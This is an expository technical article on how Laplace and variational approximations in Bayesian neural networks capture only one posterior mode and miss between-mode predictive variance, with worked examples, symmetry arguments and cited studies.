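# Single-mode approximations in Bayesian neural networks: how they miss separate predictions, and how to detect it

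## Posterior modes and predictive distributions in Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that determine its output for a given input. Ordinary training picks one setting of the weights that fits the training examples. The Bayesian approach starts from a prior, a distribution describing which weights are plausible before any data arrive, and combines it with the training data to obtain the posterior, the distribution over weights given those data. A prediction averages the outputs of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. The method's main practical appeal is that the averaged prediction becomes uncertain where plausible settings disagree about an input.

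Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic neural network exactly, so practitioners approximate it. Many approximations describe only the region around one posterior mode, a local peak of the posterior density over weights. The best known of these single-mode approximations is the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centered at the peak whose width comes from the curvature of the training loss there. But a neural network's posterior usually has many modes. Whether missing the others matters depends on what the networks at those modes predict.

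### Bayes' rule and the MAP estimate

Write w for the weights, D for the training data (inputs xᵢ with targets yᵢ) and f(x; w) for the network's output at input x. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Here p(w) is the prior, and the likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the observed targets if w were the correct setting. The denominator p(D) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. It does not depend on w, so it only rescales the product of the likelihood and the prior. But computing it requires integrating over as many dimensions as the network has weights, which makes the exact posterior intractable.

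Finding a peak is much easier. Suppose the targets equal the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/α. Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule gives

−log p(w | D) = (1/2σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w))² + (α/2) ‖w‖² + constant

The sum is the squared training error. The term with ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights, is the penalty on large weights called weight decay. Multiplying the expression by 2σ² gives the usual regularized loss, with penalty coefficient ασ². Minimizing that loss therefore maximizes the posterior density, and the minimizer is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. In classification, the cross-entropy loss replaces the squared error, and the rest of the argument is the same.

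Strictly speaking, the MAP estimate is the highest mode of the posterior. Gradient-based training only reduces the loss from its starting point, so in practice the term is used for whichever mode training reaches. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski et al., 2021) lists random initialization and the random order of the data among the reasons why repeated training ends in different local optima, and notes that the resulting models can differ significantly in their predictions for single inputs.

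A model with a single weight illustrates this. Let f(x; w) = w² + wx, and let the only training example be x = 0, y = 1. At x = 0 the output is w², so the data constrain the size of w but not its sign. The posterior has two equally high peaks, close to w = 1 and w = −1 if the noise and the weight penalty are small. Training leads to the peak with the same sign as the initial weight, and the training error is the same at both peaks.

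### From weights to predictions

The predictive distribution is the distribution of the output y at an input x, averaged over the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, treat ordinary training as a crude approximation to this integral that puts all the posterior probability on a single point. They say the approximation does little harm when the posterior is sharply peaked and predictions hardly vary across the region where its mass lies. They argue that modern networks are usually far from meeting this condition, because many different parameter settings are about equally plausible given the data.

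Two kinds of uncertainty enter the predictive distribution. Data uncertainty (also called aleatoric) is noise in the outcome itself, and it would remain even if the correct weights were known. Model uncertainty (epistemic) is uncertainty about which function is correct, and the right additional data would reduce it. For regression with constant noise the two simply add up:

Var(y | x, D) = σ² + Var_w[f(x; w)]

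where the last term is the variance of the network's output as w ranges over the posterior. In the one-weight model with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the networks at the two peaks output 2 and 0 at x = 1. The noise contributes a variance of 0.01 there, the uncertainty about the function roughly 1. Further measurements at x = 0 would never settle the sign of w, while one measurement at x = 1 would almost certainly do so. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) puts the underlying assumption plainly: a Bayesian average supposes that one setting of the weights is correct, and averages only because limited data do not single it out.

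In practice, an average over a finite set of networks approximates the integral. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from the posterior by a random walk through weight space. Successive samples are correlated, but *Multi-modal Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates with Conjugate Last-Layer Estimation* (2025) notes that they follow the posterior as their number approaches infinity. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a version of MCMC that uses gradients to take longer steps. R-hat checks such sampling by comparing the spread between separate runs with the spread within them, and is near 1 when the runs agree. Deep ensembles skip the random walk and instead average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts.

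### Three claims about several modes

Statements that a Bayesian neural network "is multimodal" can mean any of the following:

- The posterior over weights has several peaks.
- The networks at those peaks compute different functions.
- The predictive distribution at a given input has several peaks.

Researchers often slide from one to the next, and neither step is safe.

Different peaks in weight space can represent the same function. For example, if we replace the one-weight model with g(x; w) = w²(1 + x) and keep the same training pair, the output at x = 0 is still w², so the posterior over w is unchanged and has the same two peaks. But now w = 1 and w = −1 both compute 1 + x. Such peaks are called equivalent modes. Ordinary networks have huge numbers of them, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. Wilson and Izmailov describe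 settings that compute similar functions as redundant in the average. An approximation that covers one of two equivalent modes can ignore the other without affecting its predictions.

Even when posterior peaks compute different functions, the predictive distribution can have a single peak. In the original model, the two posterior peaks compute roughly 1 + x and 1 − x. These lines cross at the training input, where the predictive distribution has one peak near 1. At x = 0.05 the lines are 0.1 apart, but there is still only one peak because noise and the spread of w around each posterior peak give each prediction a standard deviation of about 0.14. At x = 1 the predictive distribution has two peaks, near 0 and near 2. The posterior is the same in all three cases, so a question about predictive modes (local peaks of the predictive distribution) must specify an input.

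Peaks can also differ greatly in mode weight, the share of posterior probability that belongs to each, so the number of peaks is a poor guide to how much an approximation leaves out. Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, give an example with a density proportional to exp(−n·I(w)), where n grows as the data become more informative and I(w) = (w² − 1)² + (w + 1)²/n. The density keeps two peaks as n grows, one at −1 and one approaching 1, and in the limit the peak at 1 holds a share of e⁻⁴/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 1.8 percent. With 1/√n in place of 1/n, the density still has two peaks for every large n, but the share of the peak near 1 shrinks to zero as n grows.

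Conversely, a posterior with one peak can produce two predictive peaks if the output is strongly nonlinear in the weights. For example, suppose f(x; w) = tanh(wx), which levels off at −1 and 1, and the posterior of w is a standard Gaussian. At x = 0.5 the outputs form one peak around 0, but at x = 3 most of them cluster near −1 and 1. The data may also have several peaks. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) points to physical systems with several stable end states, where a small disturbance determines which one the system reaches. These peaks are part of data uncertainty and would remain even if the weights were known perfectly. The same paper observes that Bayesian neural networks in practice tend to produce one broad output peak even when the distribution over weights has several.

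### The two-peak rule

In the simplest case, two posterior modes have equal weight, and each gives a Gaussian prediction at x with the same standard deviation s, noise included. The mixture of these predictions has two peaks if and only if their means are more than 2s apart. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, trace this result back to 1904 and give a short proof.

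A Gaussian curve with standard deviation s bends downward within s of its mean and upward outside that range. If the two means are more than 2s apart, their midpoint lies more than s from both, so both curves bend upward there and so does their sum. By symmetry the sum is level at the midpoint, which is therefore a valley with a peak on either side. If the means are less than 2s apart, both curves bend downward at the midpoint, which is therefore a peak. It is the only peak, because any other would have a mirror image, making at least three, and a mixture of two Gaussians on a line never has more than two. If the means are exactly 2s apart, the curvature at the midpoint is zero, but the fourth derivative is negative, so the midpoint is still the only peak.

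The paper's example is the heights of young American adults. The survey means are 69.3 inches for men and 64.1 for women, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. The means differ by 5.2 inches, which is less than the sum of the standard deviations, and the combined curve has one peak, although textbooks often present it as having two.

Just past the threshold, two peaks are hard to see. At a separation of 2.2s the valley is less than 3 percent lower than the peaks; for a dip of 36 percent, Schilling and colleagues find, the separation must be about 3s. Unequal weights raise the bar further. With a 30–70 split and equal widths, two peaks appear only beyond about 2.7s. For very lopsided splits, Améndola, Engström and Haase (2017), in *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures*, restate a useful sufficient condition: with weights q and 1 − q there is only one peak whenever the separation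 is at most

2s √(1 + |log q − log(1 − q)| / 2)

For a mode with a 1.8 percent share, as in the earlier example, the logarithms differ by exactly 4, so the mixture has only one peak at separations up to about 3.5s.

Because s includes the noise, noisy data can hide modes that are clearly distinct as functions. For example, if two equally weighted modes predict 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 from the weights, they are five standard deviations apart without noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises s to about 0.54, so the threshold of 1.08 exceeds the gap and only one peak is left. It is therefore better to look for separate modes in the outputs f(x; w) of individual networks, before adding the noise.

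One mode can be an inadequate summary even when the predictive distribution has a single peak. Two equally weighted modes exactly 2s apart form one peak, but the variance of the mixture is s² + s² = 2s², twice that of either mode alone. An approximation built on one of them would give half the true variance at that input.

The rule also applies only to one-dimensional Gaussians, and real predictions need not be Gaussian. For networks with several outputs, the number of peaks may not even match the number of Gaussians in the mixture. Améndola and colleagues show two elongated Gaussians in the plane, crossing near the origin, whose mixture has three peaks, one near each mean and a third where the two overlap.

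### Why classification looks different

A classification network outputs a probability for each class, and averaging over the posterior gives

p(class c | x, D) = ∫ p(class c | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This is a single vector of class probabilities, however many modes the posterior has. Classes also have no natural order or distance, so two classes with high probability are not two peaks in the sense of the rule above.

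Suppose a posterior has two equally weighted modes. For a given image, the networks at one mode assign "cat" a probability of 0.95 and "dog" 0.05, and the networks at the other assign the reverse. Averaging them gives a predictive distribution of 0.5 for each class. Now suppose every plausible network outputs 0.5 for each class because the image is too blurred to classify. The predictive distribution is the same in both cases, even though the networks disagree only in the first.

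The two cases differ only before the networks' outputs are averaged. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to draw weight settings from the posterior, run the network once with each, and compute summary measures from the outputs. The entropy of the average output measures total uncertainty and is 1 bit in both cases. The average entropy of the individual outputs measures data uncertainty and is about 0.29 bits for the contradictory networks and 1 bit for those given a blurred picture. Subtracting it from the total gives the model uncertainty, also called mutual information, which measures how much the networks disagree and is 0.71 bits in the first case and 0 in the second.

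Disagreement between parameter settings can also change the predicted class. Suppose three settings have posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first classifies a loan as safe while the other two classify it as risky. The MAP estimate predicts "safe", but the Bayesian average gives "risky" a probability of 0.6.

Disagreement between sampled networks does not prove that the posterior has separate modes, because networks within one broad mode can also disagree. Outputs that cluster near 0.05 and 0.95, with few in between, are stronger evidence of separate modes. But they can also come from a single mode, because class probabilities level off near 0 and 1.

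## How a single-mode approximation computes uncertainty, and what it leaves out

A single-mode approximation starts from one trained network. It estimates how far the weights can move before the fit to the training data becomes clearly worse, then converts that range of weights into a range of predictions. A second posterior mode far away in weight space does not change the result.

### The Laplace approximation

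Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, trace the idea to a method for approximating integrals that Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in 1774. Denker and LeCun (1990), in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, applied the technique to neural networks, without using Laplace's name, to compute the mean and variance of the outputs consistent with the training data. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, made the technique part of a general Bayesian treatment that gives error bars on weights and outputs.

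The derivation begins with the negative log posterior, leaving out its constant:

L(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

A second-order Taylor expansion around the MAP estimate w* gives

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + gᵀ(w − w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where g is the gradient of L at w* and H is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives there. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the middle term disappears. The posterior density is proportional to exp(−L(w)), and therefore

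p(w | D) ≈ constant × exp(−½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*))

The approximation is a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance Σ = H⁻¹. Its variance is larger in directions where the loss around w* is flatter.

For the one-weight model f(x; w) = w² + wx, trained on the single example x = 0, y = 1, the Laplace approximation covers only one of two equally good peaks. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a negligible weight penalty, L(w) = 50(1 − w²)². Its second derivative at w = 1 is 400, so the Laplace approximation there is a Gaussian with variance 1/400 and standard deviation 0.05. The other peak, at w = −1, is 40 standard deviations away and gets practically no probability.

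Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, stress that the approximation is Gaussian because the expansion is cut off after the quadratic term, which is no evidence that the posterior itself is Gaussian. They note that the posterior may well have several modes. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, likewise describe Laplace posteriors as "mode-centric, local descriptions of uncertainty".

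The same expansion also yields an estimate of the marginal likelihood, because the integral of a Gaussian has a closed form. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, give it as

log p(D) ≈ log p(D, w*) − ½ log |H / 2π|

where the bars denote the determinant. If the posterior has several well-separated modes, this formula covers only the region around w*. Comparing its value across modes gives estimates of their mode weights, which depend on width as well as height. For example, if two peaks are equally high but one is ten times as wide in a single direction, the wider one has ten times the weight. A lone Laplace approximation makes no such comparison, and in effect it gives its own mode a weight of 1.

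### The Gauss-Newton substitute for the Hessian

For regression with Gaussian noise, the Hessian is

H = (1/σ²) Σᵢ [J(xᵢ)ᵀ J(xᵢ) − (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w*)) ∇²f(xᵢ; w*)] + αI

Here J(x) is the row of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, evaluated at w*, and αI comes from the prior. The term with ∇²f requires second derivatives of the whole network, which take a lot of computation. It can also give the Hessian negative eigenvalues when training stops short of an exact minimum. A negative eigenvalue would mean a negative variance, which no Gaussian can have.

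The generalized Gauss-Newton approximation drops the term:

H ≈ (1/σ²) Σᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀ J(xᵢ) + αI

Computing this matrix requires only first derivatives, and all its eigenvalues are at least α. In classification, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output replaces 1/σ². With two classes, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class.

Dropping the term is exact if every residual yᵢ − f(xᵢ; w*) is zero, or if the network is linear in its weights. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, consider zero residuals unrealistic and a sign of overfitting. They therefore favor the second justification, that using the Gauss-Newton matrix amounts to replacing the network with its linear approximation around w*.

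Even this simpler matrix is usually too large to store. For a small image classifier with 44,000 weights, it would have about 1.9 billion entries, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Practitioners therefore keep only the diagonal, a block for each layer, the last layer, or the directions of highest curvature.

### Sampled and linearized predictions

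The Gaussian over weights still has to be converted into a distribution over outputs. Sampled Laplace, which Rodemann and colleagues describe as the usual procedure, does this by drawing weight settings from the Gaussian and averaging the real network's predictions over them.

Linearized Laplace replaces the network with a straight-line approximation in the weights:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w*) + J(x)(w − w*)

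A linear function of a Gaussian variable is again Gaussian, so no sampling is necessary in regression. The predictive distribution is

p(y | x, D) ≈ N( f(x; w*), σ² + J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ )

The first part of the variance is the noise. The second part is large if the output at x is sensitive to weights that the training data leave uncertain. In the one-weight model, J(x) = 2w + x, which equals 3 at w = 1 and x = 1, so the variance from the weights is 3² × 0.0025 = 0.0225, a standard deviation of 0.15. Linearized Laplace predicts 2 ± 0.15 before noise, while the network at the other peak outputs 0.

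In regression, linearized Laplace always gives a predictive distribution with one peak, at the trained network's output. This follows from the formula, whatever the data or the true posterior. A single peak is therefore no evidence that the true posterior's predictions agree.

Sampled Laplace has no such restriction, because a nonlinear network can map one Gaussian over the weights to several groups of outputs. The earlier example f(x; w) = tanh(wx) does this at x = 3. But the groups need not correspond to modes of the true posterior. Immer and colleagues fitted a two-weight model, f(x; w, b) = 5 tanh(wx + b), to points whose class changes from 0 to 1 as x increases. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo found only positive slopes w in the posterior. The Laplace approximation, which is symmetric around its center, also extended to negative slopes, where the sampled networks predicted the classes in the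 wrong order.

For classification, the linearized outputs are Gaussian only before the softmax, which converts them to class probabilities. If that Gaussian is wide, the probabilities can still cluster near 0 and 1. Weber and colleagues note that computing the averaged prediction then requires sampling or a further approximation.

### Why sampled predictions often underfit

Sampled Laplace often fits even the training data badly, although one would expect it to be more accurate because it uses the real network. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the same network and prior. Sampled Laplace classified 14.6 percent of the test images correctly, not far above the 10 percent expected from guessing, while linearized Laplace reached 92.6 percent. On the photographs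 of CIFAR-10, Immer and colleagues measured 21.7 percent for sampling and 81.4 percent for linearization, compared with 80.9 percent for the trained network alone.

The explanation is that an overparameterized network, one with more weights than it needs to fit the training data, has flat directions. Each training output adds at most one direction of curvature to the Gauss-Newton sum. J(xᵢ) maps every remaining direction to zero at all training inputs, so moving along one doesn't change the linearized network's training predictions. Only the prior limits the spread in these directions, and the variance is 1/α. The real network's training predictions stay constant only for very small steps.

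Roy and colleagues use the network f(x) = w₁ ReLU(w₂x) as an illustration, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the training example is x = 1, y = 1 and the trained weights are both close to 1. Every positive pair with w₁w₂ = 1 fits perfectly, and these pairs form a curve. The Gaussian stretches along the tangent to this curve at (1, 1). If w₁ rises by t and w₂ falls by t, the linearized output remains 1, but the real output is (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t². With a prior variance of 1, a step of one standard deviation along the tangent gives t ≈ 0.71, which reduces the real output to 0.5. A large network has thousands or millions of such directions, and a typical sample moves along all of them at once.

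Two of Roy and colleagues' results support this account. Adding training data, which leaves fewer flat directions, reduced the underfitting. They also built a sampler that avoids the flat directions by moving only in directions that change the training predictions, which it recalculates after every step. It reached 98.7 percent accuracy on MNIST using the real network. A cruder remedy is to narrow the Gaussian. In Immer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, a version with an artificially reduced spread reached 80.8 percent with sampling. But Roy and colleagues point out that tightening the prior to prevent underfitting also shrinks the predictive uncertainty almost to zero.

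Weber and colleagues fitted a small network to noisy samples of a sine curve and compared predictions with and without linearization, using 16 combinations of curvature approximation and calibration method. Linearized predictions gave the data a higher probability in 14 of them. The other two combinations used only the diagonal of the curvature matrix.

Linearized intervals can also be too narrow for reasons unrelated to other modes, so poor coverage alone does not show that an approximation has missed one. Raha and colleagues prove, for an idealized measure of predictive variance, that keeping only a subset of the weights never gives more variance than the full linearized approximation. Edeling and Coveney kept up to 50 directions of highest curvature in a regression problem. Their nominal 95 percent intervals covered about 75 percent of held-out points with 100 training examples, and about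 40 percent with 1,000. The variance in the retained directions shrank as the data grew, and the approximation left out the flatter directions that could have made up for it.

### Why variational inference tends to pick one mode

Variational inference does not rely on the curvature at a single point. It searches a family of simple distributions, here Gaussians, for the member q closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

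KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(w) log [ q(w) / p(w | D) ] dw

The posterior density in this formula contains the unknown marginal likelihood, but rearranging the terms isolates it:

KL(q‖p) = log p(D) − { E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q‖prior) }

Since log p(D) does not depend on q, minimizing the divergence is the same as maximizing the expression in braces, the evidence lower bound. This bound is higher when q favors weights that fit the data and lower when q is far from the prior. At the optimum, the inverse covariance of the Gaussian equals the curvature of L averaged over q, whereas the Laplace approximation uses only the curvature at the peak.

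This averaging extends only as far as q does, because the integral weights every point by q(w). A region where q is practically zero contributes almost nothing, even if the posterior has a large peak there. A region where q has substantial probability and the posterior has almost none adds a large penalty, because the logarithm of their ratio is large. A single Gaussian that covers two distant modes incurs this penalty because it must also cover the low-probability space between them.

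The price of ignoring a mode is easy to calculate if the modes are well separated. Suppose q matches the shape of one mode with mode weight π. Throughout that region the posterior density is π times q, so the logarithm is constant and

KL(q‖p) ≈ −log π

The penalty for fitting only one of two equal modes is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). This penalty stays the same however far away the other mode is and however different its predictions are, whereas the penalty for covering both modes keeps rising with the distance between them.

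When modes are close together, a broad Gaussian can have lower divergence than a Gaussian on one mode. For two equally weighted Gaussian modes on a line, the best broad Gaussian has the lower divergence only up to a separation of about 5.6 standard deviations. The peaks of the one-weight model are 40 standard deviations apart, far past this point.

The optimization does not necessarily find the largest mode. A Gaussian fitted to a smaller, well-separated mode is also a local optimum, so the result depends on the starting point, as in ordinary training. Mean-field variational inference, which treats all weights as independent, has additional limits that a later section covers.

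The opposite divergence, KL(p‖q), weights each point by its posterior density, so it heavily penalizes an approximation that misses a mode. The Gaussian that minimizes it has the same mean and covariance as the posterior. But calculating these requires averaging over the whole posterior, which the approximation was meant to avoid.

### The missing between-mode variance

The law of total variance shows what a single mode leaves out. Let mode k have mode weight πₖ, and let its predictions at x have mean mₖ and variance sₖ². With m as the weighted average of the means, the variance of the full predictive distribution is

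Var(y | x, D) = Σₖ πₖ sₖ² + Σₖ πₖ (mₖ − m)²

The first sum is the within-mode variance and the second is the between-mode variance. A perfect description of mode 1 would give s₁², which can be above or below the average within-mode variance. It contains nothing of the second sum. With two modes, the between-mode variance simplifies to

π₁π₂ (m₁ − m₂)²

so it grows with the square of the disagreement and, for a given disagreement, is largest when the modes have equal weight.

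The table applies this to the one-weight model, leaving out noise and using the linearized variance at each peak:

| Input x | Prediction at w = 1 | Prediction at w = −1 | Laplace variance at w = 1 | Average within-mode variance | Between-mode variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0125 | 1 |
| −2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 4 |

The Laplace approximation misses none of the variance at the training input, but at x = 1 it gives only about 2 percent of the correct variance. At x = −2 the two networks' outputs differ by 4, yet the linearized variance at w = 1 is zero because the derivative of the output with respect to the weight is zero. Sampling networks from the approximation gives outputs at x = −2 with a standard deviation of only about 0.004.

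More data can make the discrepancy worse. With n measurements at x = 0, the curvature at each peak is n times as large, so the within-mode variance falls in proportion to 1/n. But the measurements still don't determine the sign of w, so the between-mode variance at x = 1 remains 1. After 100 measurements, the Laplace approximation at w = 1 would predict 2 ± 0.015 at x = 1, even though the other mode's prediction of 0 is just as probable.

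### A prediction with two unequal modes

Suppose a network's posterior has two modes. At some input, the mode with 60% of the posterior probability predicts +1 and the mode with 40% predicts −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. To keep the arithmetic in one dimension, suppose also that the output equals a single weight and that there is no noise. The divergence between distributions over the weight is then the same as the divergence between distributions over predictions.

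Suppose the posterior has two modes with weights 0.6 and 0.4, whose predictions have means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 each. The overall mean is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. The within-mode variance is 0.2² = 0.04, and the between-mode variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 2² = 0.96, for a total of 1.00. An approximation built on either mode includes only the within-mode variance, so it gives 4 percent of the total variance and a fifth of the standard deviation.

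The 95 percent interval from the larger mode runs from 0.61 to 1.39. It contains 95 percent of that mode and almost none of the other, so it holds 0.95 × 0.6 = 57 percent of the total probability. The table compares the Gaussian on the larger mode with one on the smaller mode and with a broad Gaussian that has the correct overall mean and variance. Divergences are in nats.

| Gaussian | 95% interval | Actual probability in the interval | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) |
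|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the mode at +1 | 0.61 to 1.39 | 57% | 0.51 | 19.3 |
| On the mode at −1 | −1.39 to −0.61 | 38% | 0.92 | 29.3 |
| Broad, mean 0.2, variance 1 | −1.76 to 2.16 | over 99.9% | 3.71 | 0.94 |

The Gaussian on the larger mode scores clearly better than the broad one on KL(q‖p), the divergence that variational inference minimizes, at 0.51 against 3.71 nats. The opposite divergence, KL(p‖q), reverses the ranking. Variational inference can therefore succeed in minimizing KL(q‖p) and still produce an interval that misses 43 percent of the probability.

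The broad Gaussian has the right variance but the wrong shape. It puts about 30 percent of its probability between −0.4 and 0.4, where the actual distribution has little more than 0.1 percent. Its most likely prediction is 0.2, which almost no plausible network would give. A mixture of two Gaussians would avoid both errors, which motivates the mixtures of Laplace approximations in a later section.

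The seriousness of the omission also depends on how the prediction will be used. If the mode at −1 had a weight of only 1 percent, the between-mode variance would still be about 0.04, enough to double the total variance. But the interval from the larger mode would contain 94 percent of the probability, close to the intended 95 percent.

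## Different weights that compute the same function, and paths between trained networks

The between-mode variance at an input is zero if all posterior modes predict the same output there. Equivalent modes predict the same output at every input because they differ only by a symmetry, which is a change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged.

### Symmetries of a two-unit network

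A network with one input and two hidden units computes

f(x) = a₁ φ(w₁x + b₁) + a₂ φ(w₂x + b₂)

where φ is the activation function. If we exchange w₁, b₁ and a₁ with w₂, b₂ and a₂, the two terms trade places and their sum stays the same. This permutation symmetry holds for every activation function.

If φ is tanh, there is also a sign-flip symmetry. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of w₁, b₁ and a₁ together doesn't change the output, and the same is true for the second unit. Two orders of the units and two signs for each unit give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 weight settings with the same function. For a layer of N units, the count is 2ᴺ N! (*Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution*, 2011). A layer of ten units has about 3.7 billion equivalent weight settings, and in a network with several hidden layers, the counts for the layers multiply.

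Tanh networks with one hidden layer have no other symmetries as long as every unit is needed, meaning that no unit has incoming or outgoing weights that are all zero, and no two units have the same incoming weights and bias up to a change of sign. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026) credit this result to Sussmann (1992) and give an elementary proof in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*. All 2ᴺ N! copies are then distinct points in weight space.

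ReLU networks have a rescaling symmetry instead of the sign flip. Multiplying w₁ and b₁ by a positive number c and dividing a₁ by c leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). Since c can vary continuously, the equivalent settings form a curve. Weight decay makes one point on the curve the most probable. For example, with w₁ = 4, a₁ = 1 and no bias, the squared weights add up to 17, but c = ½ gives w₁ = a₁ = 2 and a sum of 8. The posterior density along the curve peaks at this balanced point, but it stays elongated in that direction however much data is collected, because no data can determine c.

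Larger architectures inherit the symmetries of their parts. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists several more symmetries, including one in transformer attention layers, where any invertible matrix can transform the query weights if the key weights compensate for it.

### Missing a copy costs nothing in prediction

Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993), in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, showed that all equivalent copies of an optimum lie on the same sphere. A Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight has equal density everywhere on a sphere around the origin, and the likelihood depends only on the function, so the posterior peaks at the copies are equally high. The peaks also have the same shape, because exchanging units or flipping signs rotates or reflects weight space without stretching it. Each of K well-separated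 copies therefore has a mode weight of 1/K.

Suppose an approximation q describes one copy perfectly. A sample from any other copy is a sample from q with its units reordered or its signs flipped, and it gives the same output at every input. Averaging over all K copies therefore gives exactly the same predictive distribution as averaging over q alone.

The divergence KL(q‖p) is nevertheless large. By the formula −log π, it equals log K, or about 22 nats for a layer of ten tanh units. Missing one of two equal modes with opposite predictions gives a divergence of only 0.69 nats. Divergence in weight space is therefore a poor guide to how much an approximation worsens predictions.

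The copies do matter for the marginal likelihood. A Laplace estimate around one of K equivalent peaks leaves out the other K − 1, so comparing networks of different widths requires adding log K to each network's estimated log marginal likelihood. The term cancels when comparing two modes of the same network that have the same number of copies.

### Neuron splitting in ReLU networks

A network with more units than its function requires has continuous sets of equivalent weights, even at the balanced scaling. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyzes these sets for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases.

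Suppose the target function is ReLU(x), which a single unit with both weights equal to 1 can compute. A network with two units can divide the work. If both weights of the first unit are √c and both weights of the second are √(1 − c), the output is

√c · ReLU(√c x) + √(1 − c) · ReLU(√(1 − c) x) = c ReLU(x) + (1 − c) ReLU(x) = ReLU(x)

The squared weights add up to 2 for every c between 0 and 1, so neither the training error nor the weight penalty changes along this curve. In general, each unit of the smallest sufficient network can split its contribution among several units of the larger one, in shares that add up to 1. With other activation functions, units with identical incoming weights can share their outgoing weights in any proportion, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes. But with tanh units, unlike in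 the ReLU split, the weight penalty varies with the proportion.

Rügamer tested the analysis on data generated by a network with five inputs and five hidden units. The fitted networks had 5, 10, 20 or 40 hidden units, and the training sets ranged from 64 to 16,384 examples. Each sampling chain started from a separately trained network, then ran the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning version of HMC. For a unit split in two, the theory predicts shares that average one half with a standard deviation of about 0.19. The sampled shares closely followed the predicted distributions for groups of 2 to 14 units.

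With five hidden units, the fitted network has no redundant units, so permuting them is the only remaining way to change the weights without changing the function. As the training set grew, the variance of the predictions disappeared, but the variance of the weights pooled over all chains stayed roughly constant. Within a single permutation region, the part of weight space that contains one ordering of the units, the weight variance disappeared too. The pooled variance remains because permuted copies of the network have different weights but give the same output. For example, if a weight is 3 in half of the copies and 1 in the other half, its variance is 1.

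Individual chains rarely reordered their units. Rügamer shows that a sampler that takes small, smooth steps and treats all units alike almost surely stays in the region where it started. The No-U-Turn Sampler doesn't meet these conditions exactly, but the expected number of changes per chain was still below one. Moves between different ways of splitting are similarly rare, because a unit's share must first fall to exactly zero.

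R-hat compares the spread between sampling runs with the spread within them. For individual weights, it can stay far above 1 even if the runs make identical predictions, because they occupy different sets of weights that compute the same function. A high R-hat for the weights is therefore weak evidence that the runs have missed some functions. Procedures that use the weights themselves can also go wrong. In one of Rügamer's experiments, a method for learning two tasks in sequence used importance scores from the first task to decide which weights to protect. Redundant units inflated these scores about sevenfold, and correcting for this reduced the error on the second task.

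These results assume that the data eventually determine a single function. They show that uncertain weights can be harmless, but not that weight variance is harmless in a network trained on limited data.

### How extra width joins separate regions

Redundant units also create routes between regions that would otherwise be separate. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, begin with a linear network,

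f(x) = (u₁v₁ + … + u_M v_M) x

trained on data with a slope of 1. With one hidden unit, a perfect fit requires u₁v₁ = 1, so the two weights are either both positive or both negative. Any path from one case to the other must pass through a point where u₁v₁ = 0 and the network ignores its input. The posterior has two separate parts, which together look like a butterfly when plotted.

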